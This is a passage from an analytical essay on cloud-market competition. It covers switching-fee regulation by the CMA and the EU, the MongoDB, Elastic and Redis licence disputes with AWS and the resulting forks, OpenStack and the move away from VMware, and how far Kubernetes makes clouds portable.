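These steps address most of the complaints about the free-switching programmes, and the promises about fees go into customers' contracts, so the companies can't quietly withdraw them as they could the earlier terms. The steps do little for a customer whose shop depends on DynamoDB. The CMA said their effect on customers' choice remained to be seen. Its board planned to review progress after six months, in the autumn of 2026. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and decided to open a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May 2026.

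The European Union's Data Act goes further on fees. It has limited switching charges to the provider's cost since January 2024 and bans them from 12 January 2027. Providers may still charge for using two clouds in parallel, but since September 2025 those charges can't exceed cost. The law also requires providers to make moving between services easier. Biglaiser and colleagues recommend combining limits on fees with easier switching.

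A second European law, the Digital Markets Act, places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between large numbers of businesses and their customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced two inquiries into whether AWS and Azure qualify, and a third into whether the law can deal with cloud services effectively. After seven months of investigation, the Commission told both companies in June 2026 that its provisional view was that both services qualify, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026).

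Gatekeepers would have to limit how much they favour their own products, work with rivals' services and let customers take their data elsewhere (Foo, *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*). Bloomberg reported in October that the Commission planned to decide in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*), but it made no decision that month. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, though the Commission had not confirmed them. A designated company has six months to comply, so customers would see few changes before the middle of 2027.

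## MongoDB, Elasticsearch and Redis against the cloud providers

Many of the databases AWS rents out began as open-source projects built by much smaller companies, which also wanted to run the databases for customers. Between 2018 and 2024, three of them, MongoDB, Elastic and Redis, changed their licences so that cloud providers could not use the companies' code to compete with them.

A company of this kind gives its database away and pays many of the programmers who improve it. It earns money from support, extra features and a managed service of its own. A cloud provider can copy the program and offer the same managed service without paying those programmers.

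Suppose AWS rents out a machine for $100 a month and spends $50 running it. A database company rents the machine and needs another $40 for support staff and programmers, so it charges its customer $140. AWS can sell the same database on the same machine for $120, and if support costs it $10, it makes $60 a month. If the customer picks the database company anyway, AWS still makes $50 on the machine. (These figures are invented.)

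AWS would have an advantage even at the same price, because its customers have already signed a contract and their security staff have approved AWS, while a new supplier may face months of checks. The *New York Times* reported in December 2019 that software companies had begun to call AWS's practice of selling open-source software as a service "strip-mining", a charge AWS rejected.

### MongoDB and the Server Side Public License

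MongoDB is a database that stores each record as a document, so a shop can keep a customer's name, address and orders together, where MySQL would usually spread them over several tables. The company behind it released it under the Affero GPL, which places no obligations on a host that runs the program unmodified. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were repackaging it as a cloud service, according to Computing's *AWS guns for MongoDB with DocumentDB service offering full compatibility*.

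On 16 October 2018 MongoDB (2018) announced that all later releases, including fixes to old versions, would use a new licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Its technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, complained that cloud vendors could too easily "capture all of the value" of a successful project. The company said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over ten years.

The SSPL copies version 3 of the GPL and replaces one section, as MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* explains. The new section applies to anyone who offers the program's functions to others as a service, even without changing the program, according to Inside Global Tech's *Understanding MongoDB's New Copyleft Open Source License* (2018). They must publish the software they use to provide the service, including management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, so that a user could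 run the same service. For AWS, that would mean publishing the control software it has always kept closed. A shop that stores its own orders in MongoDB has no new duties.

MongoDB's new licence did not stop Amazon from announcing DocumentDB, a managed database that works with programs written for MongoDB, on 9 January 2019 (*Fully managed MongoDB compatible database service*, 2019). DocumentDB contains no MongoDB code, and Amazon must have started work on it well before the licence changed, according to DBTA's *Amazon's War with MongoDB Heats Up*.

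Amazon's DocumentDB imitates the replies that a MongoDB server would send, as Amazon's Jeff Barr explained in iTnews' *AWS creates MongoDB-compatible managed database*. A program written for MongoDB therefore needs few changes to work with DocumentDB. Amazon copied the behaviour of MongoDB 3.6, which came out before the SSPL. Packt Hub reported that MongoDB objected that its own licences covered the interface too, while AWS said the interface came under the permissive Apache licence. DocumentDB stayed on the market despite the dispute.

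MongoDB's managed service, Atlas, runs on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so its customers can change cloud provider but depend on MongoDB. DocumentDB customers depend on AWS, although the interface DocumentDB shares with MongoDB makes moving to MongoDB easier than leaving DynamoDB would be.

### Why the Open Source Initiative objected

MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the SSPL on the day it announced the licence. It sent a revised version in November and withdrew it in March 2019. According to the Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the Initiative never formally refused, but MongoDB gave up when approval had clearly become impossible.

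The main objection was that the SSPL breaks the rule on fields of use by putting a heavy burden on hosting. Bruce Perens, the main author of *The Open Source Definition*, raised this in February 2019, according to *SSPL is a free license* (rqosa, 2025), a reader's comment on the news site LWN. Perens also thought the SSPL broke the rule that a licence may not restrict other software. Unlike ordinary copyleft, the SSPL covers even a separate backup program that runs beside the database. Taken literally, it might even cover the operating system, and a host could not put Linux under the SSPL because thousands of other people own its copyright.

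Some open-source users think the Initiative got this wrong. geek.co.il's *Imported Rant* (2024) argues that the only meaningful difference between the SSPL and the GPL is that the SSPL makes life harder for cloud providers, and that those providers spread doubt about it for their own benefit. Large cloud companies do sponsor the Initiative, and most users would never notice the new section. But the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora also decided that the SSPL was not a free licence. Even if the motive is sympathetic, a licence meant to keep one kind of business from using the program fairly clearly breaks the definition.

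### Elastic and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a database for searching large amounts of text, such as product descriptions or server error logs. Shay Banon published it in 2010 under the permissive Apache licence and co-founded Elastic two years later. Amazon began selling a managed version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service in 2015, and Elastic sued Amazon over the name in 2019. That year AWS also released its own free package of Elasticsearch, which included security features that Elastic had kept out of the open version.

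On 14 January 2021 Elastic announced that it would drop the Apache licence. Users of new versions could choose between the SSPL and the Elastic License, which lets people use and change the code but not sell it as a managed service. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* blamed cloud providers that sold the product without investing in it. It also said that more than 90% of new downloads were already under the Elastic License, so most people who installed the program themselves had accepted a licence that was not open source.

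Elastic had promised in 2018 that it would never change the Apache licence on this code. Drew DeVault, a programmer quoted in InfoQ (2021), argued that Elasticsearch belonged to its 1,573 contributors, who had kept their copyright. However, they had given Elastic permission to distribute their work, and the Apache licence lets anyone build on the code and release the result under stricter terms. Elastic could therefore change the terms for new versions, but the versions it had already released remained available under the Apache licence.

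A week after the announcement, Amazon promised an Apache-licensed fork based on version 7.10, the last open release. AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* said the company was ready to maintain the code alone if necessary. The fork became OpenSearch in April 2021, according to Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source again*, and Amazon renamed its managed service to match.

In August 2024 Elastic added the Affero GPL as a third license option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. In an explanation Elastic published, Banon wrote that the company had expected a fork with a different name and that the earlier license change had been painful but "it worked". He mostly meant that customers no longer confused Amazon's product with Elastic's. Amazon still sold a managed search service and had assigned its own programmers to it.

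Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. By then, the foundation counted more than 700 million downloads of the software. Automated systems download the same program repeatedly, so the count is a poor guide to how many organisations use it.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis keeps data in memory, where programs can read it much faster than from a disk. A website might use it to remember who has logged in. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo published Redis in 2009 under the permissive BSD licence. The company that later took over the project restricted some of its add-ons in 2018 but left the core under BSD, as ScyllaDB's *The Dark Side of MongoDB's New License* (2018) noted.

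On 20 March 2024 the company behind Redis changed the licence of the core software too, offering new versions under either the SSPL or its own licence, which forbids selling Redis as a managed service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last BSD-licensed version, with support from AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle.

The fork came quickly because many of the people who understood the code worked for other companies. Tencent employees had written about a quarter of the recent changes to Redis, while Redis's own employees had written only about a fifth. The project's five-person core team included one engineer each from AWS and Alibaba. OpenSearch, by contrast, started mainly with Amazon staff.

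Valkey ran programs written for Redis without changes, and the Linux distributions Fedora and Arch replaced Redis with it. In October 2024 AWS began offering Valkey for 20% less than Redis on ordinary machines, and 33% less on the version that scales automatically. AWS paid no licence fee for the old Redis versions it was selling either, so it could have cut their price at any time, but it offered a lower price only when it wanted customers to move to Valkey.

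In May 2025 Redis added the Affero GPL as a third licence option, as Elastic had done. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the earlier licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, Valkey. He admitted that the change had hurt relations with Redis's community. The return to an open-source licence has not reunited the two projects. Redis can use Valkey's code, but Valkey can't use Redis's new code without putting the combined program under the Affero licence, which Google bans.

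### What the companies earned

MongoDB gives the clearest figures, because it sells shares to the public and for years reported how much of its revenue came from Atlas.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Atlas's share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | about $50 million | 11% |
| January 2019 | $85.5 million | 32% |
| January 2020 | $123.5 million | about 40% |
| October 2025 | $628.3 million | 75% |
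| October 2026 | $781.7 million | about 78% |

The first share comes from MongoDB's results for that quarter, the 2019 row from MongoDB (2019), and the 2025 row from MongoDB (2025). The 2020 and 2026 shares are calculated from Atlas's growth rate, which was 29% in the latest quarter according to *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate* (Wheatley, 2026).

MongoDB grew quickly after it adopted the new licence, but that growth had begun earlier. Atlas was already growing several times over each year when the licence changed, two weeks before the quarter to January 2019 began. The company's revenue rose 61% in the year of the change and 58% in the year after. AWS might have taken many more customers if it could have run MongoDB's newest code, but the revenue figures can't show whether it would have.

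Elastic's record is just as hard to interpret. Its revenue grew 42% in the year to April 2021, when the new terms had been in force for only a few months, and 42% again the following year. Growth had slowed to 17% by the year to April 2025, when revenue was $1.48 billion, 46% of it from Elastic's own managed service. Redis was a private company throughout and published no comparable accounts.

Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk compared the revenue and market value of several software companies before and after they changed their licences, and reported in August 2024 no clear sign that the change had helped them. Only a handful of companies have made such a change, and managed services were growing quickly for everyone at the time, so a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

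MongoDB has recently begun to make money, but by July 2026 its losses since its founding still exceeded its profits by about $1.87 billion, according to its accounts (MongoDB, 2026). In the quarter to July it spent $174 million on providing its subscriptions, or 23 cents of each dollar of subscription revenue. That cost includes what it pays cloud providers to run Atlas, so AWS earns some money from MongoDB's customers as well as from AWS's own customers.

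### Cantrill's forecast and the strip-mining charge

Bryan Cantrill, then the technology chief of Joyent, a small cloud company, argued in *Open source confronts its midlife crisis* (December 2018) that the new licences would fail. He wrote that the database companies' real problem was that they had no good way to make money, and that the large cloud providers were better at running services. In his view, a provider that met a restrictive licence would never buy a licence. It would either build on another open program or take the parts that were still open and write the rest itself, a trivial expense for companies that were already designing their own processors.

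Amazon announced DocumentDB less than four weeks later, and OpenSearch and Valkey followed the pattern he described. He was right that the licences wouldn't keep the largest providers out.

Cantrill was too confident in his other predictions. Alibaba bought the right to offer new versions of MongoDB in October 2019, and Microsoft kept a commercial agreement with Redis after Redis changed its licence in 2024. Paying was evidently worthwhile for a provider that did not want to write or maintain its own version. Cantrill also called restrictive licensing a "death warrant" for a project's community, but MongoDB now has more than 70,000 customers, up from 7,400 when it changed its licence. His advice to sell a managed service was better than his forecast, since most of MongoDB's growth came from its managed service.

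The charge of strip-mining says that cloud firms take the money from open source and put nothing back, until nobody can afford to write the software. MongoDB doesn't fit this well. It spent $214 million on research and development in the quarter to July 2026 alone, over two-thirds of what it had spent in the whole decade before the SSPL. But the companies that grew large enough to publish accounts are the survivors. RethinkDB, another open database company, closed in 2016, and the Linux Foundation had to buy its assets to give the project a permissive licence. (Its founders mostly blamed a difficult market and their own choices, so it is weak evidence against the cloud providers.)

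The charge that Amazon contributed little was fairer for Elasticsearch than for Redis. When AWS defended its record on Elasticsearch, it listed nine sets of changes it had offered to the project, very few for a company that had sold the program for five years. It also counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the open search library inside Elasticsearch. Employees of cloud companies had been doing a large share of the work on Redis until the new licence drove them away.

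The forks mainly protected people who bought the database from a cloud provider, because most others could have kept using Elasticsearch or Redis for free under the new terms. MongoDB's users got no major fork, although anyone could have forked the last Affero version. Amazon already had DocumentDB, and a fork would have carried the Affero terms that cloud firms dislike.

A licence change seems to produce a serious fork when companies with many programmers want one, and in these cases those companies also dominate hosting. OpenSearch and Valkey limited what Elastic and Redis could charge but put much less pressure on AWS. Valkey did add a little, because customers can rent the same program from Google or Oracle or run it themselves.

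### PostgreSQL, which has no owner

PostgreSQL, a database that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1986, has avoided these disputes. Its licence is as permissive as Redis's was, and cloud providers sell the database on a huge scale. But no company owns the project, and a very large number of contributors hold the copyright. A firm can sell its own closed version, but it can't change the terms on which everyone else gets the next release.

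A core team of volunteers and company employees administers the PostgreSQL project. By custom, no company may employ more than half of its members. In 2020 EDB, which sells PostgreSQL support, bought a competitor and ended up employing three of the five members. The team then added two members from other companies, which brought EDB's share down to three of seven.

Several competing companies, including Microsoft and AWS, pay programmers to work on PostgreSQL. Their reasons resemble those of the companies that work on Linux, and none of them needs the project itself to make money. Cantrill pointed out that some of the best open-source software comes from companies that needed it for their own business, and he thought this also led to fewer fights over licences.

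PostgreSQL has gained users steadily. In Stack Overflow's yearly survey of programmers, the share who used it rose from 33% in 2018 to 56% in 2025, while MongoDB's share stayed at about a quarter. The respondents vary from year to year, and the survey measures use rather than spending, but the difference in growth is large.

Shared ownership has done less to stop cloud providers from adding closed parts. Amazon has offered ordinary PostgreSQL as a managed service since 2013. In 2017 it added a version of Aurora, its own database, that accepts PostgreSQL's commands but stores data in a closed system that runs only at AWS. Google has a similar product called AlloyDB. A customer who uses only standard features can move from Aurora to another PostgreSQL host without rewriting much code. That is much easier than leaving DynamoDB, although the customer's other ties to AWS remain.

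PostgreSQL has also become the basis for a competitor to MongoDB. In January 2025 Microsoft published DocumentDB, a set of extensions that let PostgreSQL run MongoDB's commands, under a permissive licence. It gave the project to the Linux Foundation in August, and AWS joined. Any host may offer this software without publishing its own management tools, because it contains none of MongoDB's code.

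## OpenStack and Kubernetes: attempts to make clouds interchangeable

Amazon published its own fork of Elasticsearch but has never published the control software that runs its cloud. OpenStack, launched in 2010, was open-source software for the same purpose, meant to let anyone run a cloud. Kubernetes, launched in 2014, added a common layer on top of existing clouds so that the same application could run on any of them.

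### What Rackspace and NASA published

In 2010, Rackspace, a Texas company, was the second-largest provider of cloud hosting, with just under 100,000 cloud customers, according to Silicon UK. NASA engineers in California had been building a private cloud called Nebula so that the agency could manage its own computing and data. They put its central component, Nova, online with a warning that it was buggy. Rackspace's engineers saw that Nova took the same approach as their own work, and the two groups announced OpenStack less than two months later, according to NASA's *In Cloud Computing, Open Source Becomes Big Business*.

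OpenStack does roughly what Amazon's closed software does. A customer requests a virtual machine through an API. OpenStack's Nova component finds a physical server with room and starts the machine through that server's hypervisor, while other components supply storage, network addresses and permissions. The hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel.

OpenStack's launch announcement compared the project to Linux, Apache and MySQL, promised a permissive licence and ruled out a separate paid edition. Rackspace said it wanted common standards and clouds that worked together. It also had a commercial reason, since customers who could later move to another OpenStack host took less risk in choosing a company much smaller than Amazon. Rackspace appointed the project's leaders at first, and an independent foundation took over in 2012.

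### Why most of the public clouds closed

HP reportedly planned to invest $1 billion in its OpenStack cloud and hire hundreds of engineers (iTnews, *HP to kill off Helion public cloud*). In October 2015 it announced that it would close the public service in January 2016. According to Schwartz (2015) in *HP Pulls Plug on Its Public Cloud Business*, the service had never gained ground on AWS. Cisco closed its OpenStack-based public cloud in 2017. Rackspace kept its own but began selling support for AWS and Azure in 2015. NASA had shut Nebula down in 2012, after a five-month test in which commercial clouds proved more reliable and better value.

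Lack of capital is one explanation. Data Center Knowledge's *HP to Shutter Helion Public Cloud in January* (2015) attributed the closure partly to the difficulty of profiting at public-cloud prices. Google's capital spending was about $10 billion in 2015, though much of that was for its search engine and other products. OpenStack saved new providers the cost of writing control software, but they still had to buy data centres.

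OpenStack also had technical weaknesses. It had its own API, so a program that started machines at AWS needed changes before it could do so on an OpenStack cloud. In 2013 Randy Bias, who ran an OpenStack company, urged the project to copy Amazon's API, but it mostly kept developing its own. To address this problem, HP bought Eucalyptus, whose software imitated AWS, in 2014. OpenStack clouds also differed from one another, because each operator chose and configured its own components. The foundation didn't start requiring compatibility tests for clouds using the OpenStack name until 2015.

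The third possible cause is governance. Dozens of competing vendors joined the project, each with features it wanted to sell, and nobody had Torvalds's authority to refuse them. The project began with two components and soon had dozens, which operators had to fit together and upgrade.

Capital and scale probably mattered most. Verizon closed its public cloud in 2016 and VMware sold its own in 2017, and neither ran on OpenStack. HP kept developing OpenStack for customers who wanted private clouds on their own machines, according to DatacenterDynamics' *HP is winding down its Helion public cloud service*. If the software had been the main problem, HP would have had little reason to keep selling it. OpenStack was complex, but that better explains why many smaller companies never tried to run it.

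The closures also hurt OpenStack's development. Its developers tested their changes on machines that public clouds donated, and Somerville (2016), in *Impact of HPE Helion Public Cloud Sunset on OpenStack Infrastructure*, warned them to expect longer waits for tests once HP's machines were gone.

### Where OpenStack survived

OpenStack did much better with organisations that already had reasons to own their computers. CERN uses it for calculations from its particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Telecoms companies account for the largest share of Red Hat's OpenStack deployments, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has run it on site since 2016.

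*Resilience for a Changing World*, the annual report of the OpenInfra Foundation, which runs OpenStack, reports that the software is in production on more than 55 million processor cores, or about 550,000 servers at 100 cores each. The figure comes from a voluntary survey, so it may miss many users, and nobody outside the project has checked it. Named users include Walmart, the British telecoms company BT and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The United Nations' computing centre has built a cloud on OpenStack to control its own infrastructure.

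Some public providers survived as well, mostly by offering a local alternative to the American companies. The French company OVHcloud builds its public cloud on OpenStack, and Deutsche Telekom has also sold one based on it. The foundation's newer members include Digital China and CECloud from China, KT Cloud from South Korea and Viettel from Vietnam. Europeans made 40% of the contributions to the first release of 2026, according to Techzine's *OpenStack Gazpacho simplifies operations and VMware migrations*.

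These providers offer an alternative to governments and banks that cannot use an American cloud, but they are too small to put much pressure on AWS's prices. OVHcloud's yearly revenue is a little over €1 billion, and AWS brings in that much in less than four days. The project's own budget is smaller still. A $300,000 increase in membership fees helped give the foundation its strongest finances in several years.

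### The exit from VMware

VMware's software divides a company's own servers into virtual machines and manages them, so it competes with OpenStack in private clouds. Broadcom, an American chip and software company, completed its $61 billion purchase of VMware in November 2023. It stopped selling permanent licences, moved customers to subscriptions and combined the products into larger, more expensive packages.

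AT&T, which was suing Broadcom, told a New York court in 2024 that Broadcom had proposed raising its annual VMware bill by 1,050%, CIO Dive reported. The two later settled. Gartner found that customers' licence costs had often risen by 300% to 400%, according to ITdaily's *Gartner*. An OpenStack white paper cites a survey of 1,000 current or recent VMware users by Civo, a cloud provider, in which 48% were paying more and nearly all of that group said their costs had at least doubled. Civo and OpenStack's supporters both gain when VMware looks expensive, but the reports from customers, analysts and rivals all indicate that many companies faced very large increases.

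TechSpot reported that AT&T estimated moving away from VMware would cost $40 million to $50 million and pay for itself very quickly. If a move costs $45 million and a new VMware contract lasts three years, staying is cheaper as long as the price increase is below $15 million a year. This ignores the yearly cost of the replacement, which for OpenStack is mostly engineers' salaries.

Many companies have considered leaving VMware. More than 80% of OpenInfra Foundation members said customers had asked them for help moving from VMware to OpenStack, and over 60% had completed a migration, according to the foundation's magazine, Superuser. Members sell this help, and a single completed migration is enough to be included in the 60%. In a survey of 300 VMware users, 90% said higher costs had led them to explore alternatives, according to TechSpot's *VMware licensing costs are driving customers toward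 multi-hypervisor and container strategies* (2026). Rimini Street, which sells independent support for VMware, ran the survey and did not say how many had moved. The most common obstacle, which 40% mentioned, was the complexity of running the new systems.

Gartner expects 35% of the workloads now running on VMware to move elsewhere by 2028, according to Techzine's *Gartner*, but says a full migration can easily take three years or more. Much of it won't go to OpenStack. Julia Palmer, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, called Nutanix, a commercial product, the most direct replacement, and thought OpenStack was often too complex for organisations without the right expertise. She also expected the hyperscalers to encourage customers to move into their public clouds, so some companies may leave one dominant supplier for another.

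Two VMware resellers describe a calmer market in *VMware Price Hike Fears Are ‘Settling Down’ In AI Era For Clients* (Haranas, 2026). Both said they had kept most of their VMware customers, and one said the cheaper rivals had about a fifth of the features. Revenue at the Broadcom division that includes VMware rose 29% in a year to $8.75 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices can raise revenue even while customers leave, so this doesn't show that few have left, but Broadcom has so far gained more from the customers who stayed than it has lost from those who left.

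In February 2026 the European Commission formally asked Broadcom for documents about alleged abusive prices and forced bundling, and in August a court refused to suspend the request, according to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*. CISPE, a trade group of European cloud providers, says that barely 20 of the 1,000 European companies that used to sell VMware services still do, as reported in El Español's *La Justicia europea denuncia la "conducta hostil" de Broadcom* (2026).

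OpenStack gave customers with enough engineers an alternative to VMware that no new owner can buy and reprice. It didn't stop Broadcom from raising prices, which isn't surprising given how long a move takes. In November 2026 Broadcom was bringing back simpler VMware licensing, according to *VMware Has a New Plan to Win Customers Back* (Between the Clouds Newsletter, 2026). It may have done so partly because customers had left or were threatening to leave.

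### Containers and orchestration

A container packages a program with the exact versions of the other software it needs, such as libraries. Without one, a program that works on a developer's laptop can fail on a server that has a different version of some library. A virtual machine solves the same problem by including a whole operating system. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so they start in seconds and use less memory than virtual machines.

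Linux had the necessary features by 2008, partly through work by Google's engineers, but few outsiders used them until Docker, a start-up, released a simple tool for making containers in 2013. A large application might need hundreds of containers on dozens of machines, and somebody has to decide where each one runs and replace it when it fails. Programmers call this work orchestration. Kubernetes does it like this:

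1. The engineers write a file that asks for, say, six copies of an online shop's checkout program, each with two gigabytes of memory.
2. Kubernetes finds machines with enough room and starts the copies.
3. It keeps comparing the file with what is actually running. If a machine with two copies on it fails, Kubernetes starts two more elsewhere.
4. To release a new version, the engineers change a line in the file, and Kubernetes replaces the copies a few at a time.

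The file doesn't mention AWS or Google, so in principle it works on any cloud that runs Kubernetes.

### Why Google gave Kubernetes away

Google had run its own services this way for about a decade, with an internal system called Borg. When three of its engineers proposed an open-source system based on the same ideas, the head of Google's infrastructure asked why the company would give away one of its most important advantages.

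The best explanation for Google's decision to open-source Kubernetes is that its cloud was far behind Amazon's in 2014. Companies were building their applications around AWS's own services, which made them harder for Google to win over. If they built on Kubernetes instead, the choice of cloud would matter less, and Google could compete on price, speed and its experience with containers. In Spolsky's terms, Google was trying to commoditise the layer that tied customers to AWS. Google had also seen the drawbacks of keeping code private. In 2004 it published a paper describing how it processed very large amounts of data but didn't release the code. Outsiders wrote an open-source imitation, Hadoop, which became the standard, and Google later had to sell a Hadoop service to cloud customers who had learned to use it.

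Google announced Kubernetes in June 2014. The next year it handed the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a new branch of the Linux Foundation, so competitors could work on Kubernetes without building up a product that Google owned. Since 2017 the CNCF has required a version to pass a test before its seller can call it certified Kubernetes. Google's compatibility tests for Android had a similar purpose, but Google alone wrote them.

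AWS had its own container service and was in no hurry to adopt a competitor's. But its customers installed Kubernetes on rented AWS machines, and by 2017 a CNCF survey found that more than half of Kubernetes users ran it there. Microsoft and AWS announced managed Kubernetes services that autumn and made them generally available in June 2018. AWS and Google now charge 10 cents an hour, or about $73 a month, for the basic service that controls a cluster, a group of machines under one Kubernetes system. They also rent out the machines, which cost far more for a large application.

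A cloud provider may sell technology that makes leaving easier because it also brings in customers' existing applications. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024) quotes an internal document from an unnamed cloud provider that believed portable containers could lead more customers to use several clouds. The provider would "double down on containers in spite of the risks" because they would speed up the move of older applications from customers' own data centres to its cloud.

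### Moving a shop from AWS to Google

Suppose an online shop runs in 20 containers on AWS's Kubernetes service. It keeps its orders in Aurora, Amazon's PostgreSQL-compatible database, and its product photos in S3. The orders and photos total 20 terabytes. The owners decide to move everything to Google Cloud.

| Part of the shop | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Containers | Run unchanged on the same type of processor, unless the code calls AWS services directly |
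| Kubernetes files | Mostly transfer, with edits for storage types and the addresses of the containers |
| Identity and permissions | Engineers recreate every rule about which person or program may do what |
| Network | Engineers rebuild the private network, firewall rules and the entrance for web traffic |
| Database | Most queries still work on Google's PostgreSQL, but the data, backups and settings must move |
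| Photos | Transfer as files, but code written for S3 may need changes |
| Monitoring | Engineers rebuild Amazon's dashboards and alarms, though open-source monitoring tools can move with the shop |
| Data transfer | About two days at one gigabit a second, and roughly $1,800 at list price unless AWS waives the fee |

The containers might move in a day. The database takes more care because customers keep ordering while the engineers copy it. The engineers copy the existing orders, then send each new one to both clouds until the two databases match. They test the new shop, stop taking orders for a few minutes, and point the web address at Google. The owners pay for both clouds during the weeks of testing.

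Many companies automate some of the rebuilding with Terraform, a tool that sets up machines and networks from written instructions. It works with all the large clouds, but the instructions name each provider's own services, so a file for AWS won't build the same network at Google. A company that switches providers can still use its staff's knowledge of the tool but must rewrite most of the files. Terraform stopped being open source in 2023, when its owner, HashiCorp, adopted a licence that restricts competitors, and the Linux Foundation took on a fork called OpenTofu.

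### Whether portability led to switching

Kubernetes is widely used, yet fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. In the CNCF's survey for 2025, 82% of organisations that used containers ran Kubernetes in production, up from 66% two years earlier. The true share is probably lower, because the respondents mostly come from the foundation's own audience.

Some cloud customers told the CMA that they used containers to keep their applications movable, and one said Kubernetes had also made development faster. Others said that moving was still difficult because the services around the containers belonged to one provider. A consulting firm said containers don't make an application portable, because they depend on the cloud's security, monitoring and storage at many points. Another customer complained about the upfront investment and about added complexity that could make its systems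 less stable.

One customer put a number on the trade-off. An application that cost £1 million to write might need another £200,000 to make it easy to move between clouds. Suppose that spending would cut the cost of a later move from £600,000 to £100,000, which are invented figures. The customer would save £500,000 if it moved and nothing on the move if it stayed, so the spending pays for itself only if the chance of moving is above 40%. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10%. (The 1% is low partly because moving is expensive, so a customer with a portable application might be likelier to go.)

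Portability is also worth paying for because a provider that knows a customer could leave for £100,000 has to be more careful about raising the price. Switching figures don't include this benefit, because it goes to customers who stay. It's hard to measure, but probably real for large companies that negotiate their own contracts. The CMA thought larger customers were more likely to use methods that keep their systems portable, and that smaller ones might have to choose between portability and low cost. One software company estimated that designing its main product to use few proprietary services, so that it could move to a private cloud, saved it $20 million a year, though the move was still onerous.

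A small saving alone doesn't seem to be enough to make customers switch providers. One customer told the CMA that it would not move everything to a competitor even if its provider raised all its prices by 5%. Several others thought the three hyperscalers were so alike that they would gain little by moving.

Surveys that count customers of several clouds are more encouraging, but they include companies that run everything at AWS except a few machines the marketing department rents from Google. In one survey, commissioned by Oracle, 98% of large companies using the public cloud were using, or planned to use, at least two infrastructure providers. The CMA found that customers tend to keep related applications on the same cloud, partly because a process that depends on two clouds stops when either one fails.

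### When compatibility helps customers

Compatibility doesn't always favour customers. Carmen Matutes and Pierre Regibeau showed in 1988 that prices can rise when buyers are able to mix parts from different sellers. Suppose a customer spends $60 a month on computing and $40 on storage. If the two only work together within one cloud, a provider that cuts its storage price enough to win the customer gains $100 of business. If the customer can mix, the same cut may win only the $40 of storage, so the provider has less reason to make it. Mixing does give customers more choice, which matters most to those who prefer one cloud for storage and another for computing.

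Kubernetes mainly makes it easier to move a whole application, and the economics of that look better for customers. As in Biglaiser and colleagues' model of egress fees, making it easier to leave a provider should hold prices down, though providers may respond by making other parts of the move harder.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found in 1985 that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. The CMA makes a similar point about clouds, where a provider with a large share has more customers to lose from compatibility and fewer to win. Google fits this pattern, since its cloud business was small when it published Kubernetes. AWS began supporting Kubernetes once its customers were using it without AWS's help, but it still sells its DynamoDB database only on its own cloud.

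## What the software cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the seven cases ended as Kubernetes did, with code that anyone can copy alongside something that only a few firms have. The table briefly answers the five questions for each case.

| Case | Did it win users? | What happened to price? | Could customers leave? | Who steered it? | Where did profit and control settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
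| Linux | Yes on servers, hardly on desktops | No licence fee, and cheap Intel machines replaced Unix ones | Yes, to another supplier or their own staff | Many companies, with Torvalds deciding | Cloud data centres |
| Apache | Yes, until nginx and Cloudflare | Free, against $1,495 to $5,000 for Netscape's | Yes, easily | A group that votes | Search, social media and Cloudflare |
| Android | Yes, on most phones | No licence fee for the open code | Makers outside China lost the Play Store if they left | Google | Google's app store and search |
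| Chromium | Yes | No change, since browsers were already free | Users could, browser makers with difficulty | Google | Google's search advertising |
| MongoDB, Elasticsearch, Redis | Yes | Free to run, with a charge for managed services | Yes, if another host offered a compatible version | One company each, until the forks | Cloud providers and the database companies' own services |
| OpenStack | Mainly in private clouds | Little effect on AWS | Yes, though OpenStack clouds differed | Rackspace, then a foundation | AWS, Microsoft and Google |
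| Kubernetes | Yes | Free to run, but the machines cost the same | Containers move easily, data and permissions don't | Google, then a foundation | AWS, Microsoft and Google |

In the layer that became open, prices usually fell and new suppliers got in. OpenStack's public clouds were the main exception.

Profit and control went to firms that owned things nobody could get by copying the code, such as data centres, a store full of apps, or years of a customer's own records. The rule that control goes to whichever layer stays scarce has the same weakness as Christensen's, because almost any profitable layer looks scarce afterwards. Early on, however, an observer could have checked whether one firm steered the project, how much capital it took to run the software, and whether open protocols made the parts around it replaceable.

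### Steering, capital and protocols

Android phones and Linux servers use the same kernel, but phone makers depend on Google because it controls the rest of Android, while hosting companies don't depend on any one supplier. A speaker whose talk LWN reported called a similar imbalance in licensing an "asymmetry". Everyone has the same rights under the GPL, but a company that owns all the copyright can also sell a closed version. Owning the copyright also let MongoDB tighten its terms, which PostgreSQL's many copyright owners could not do.

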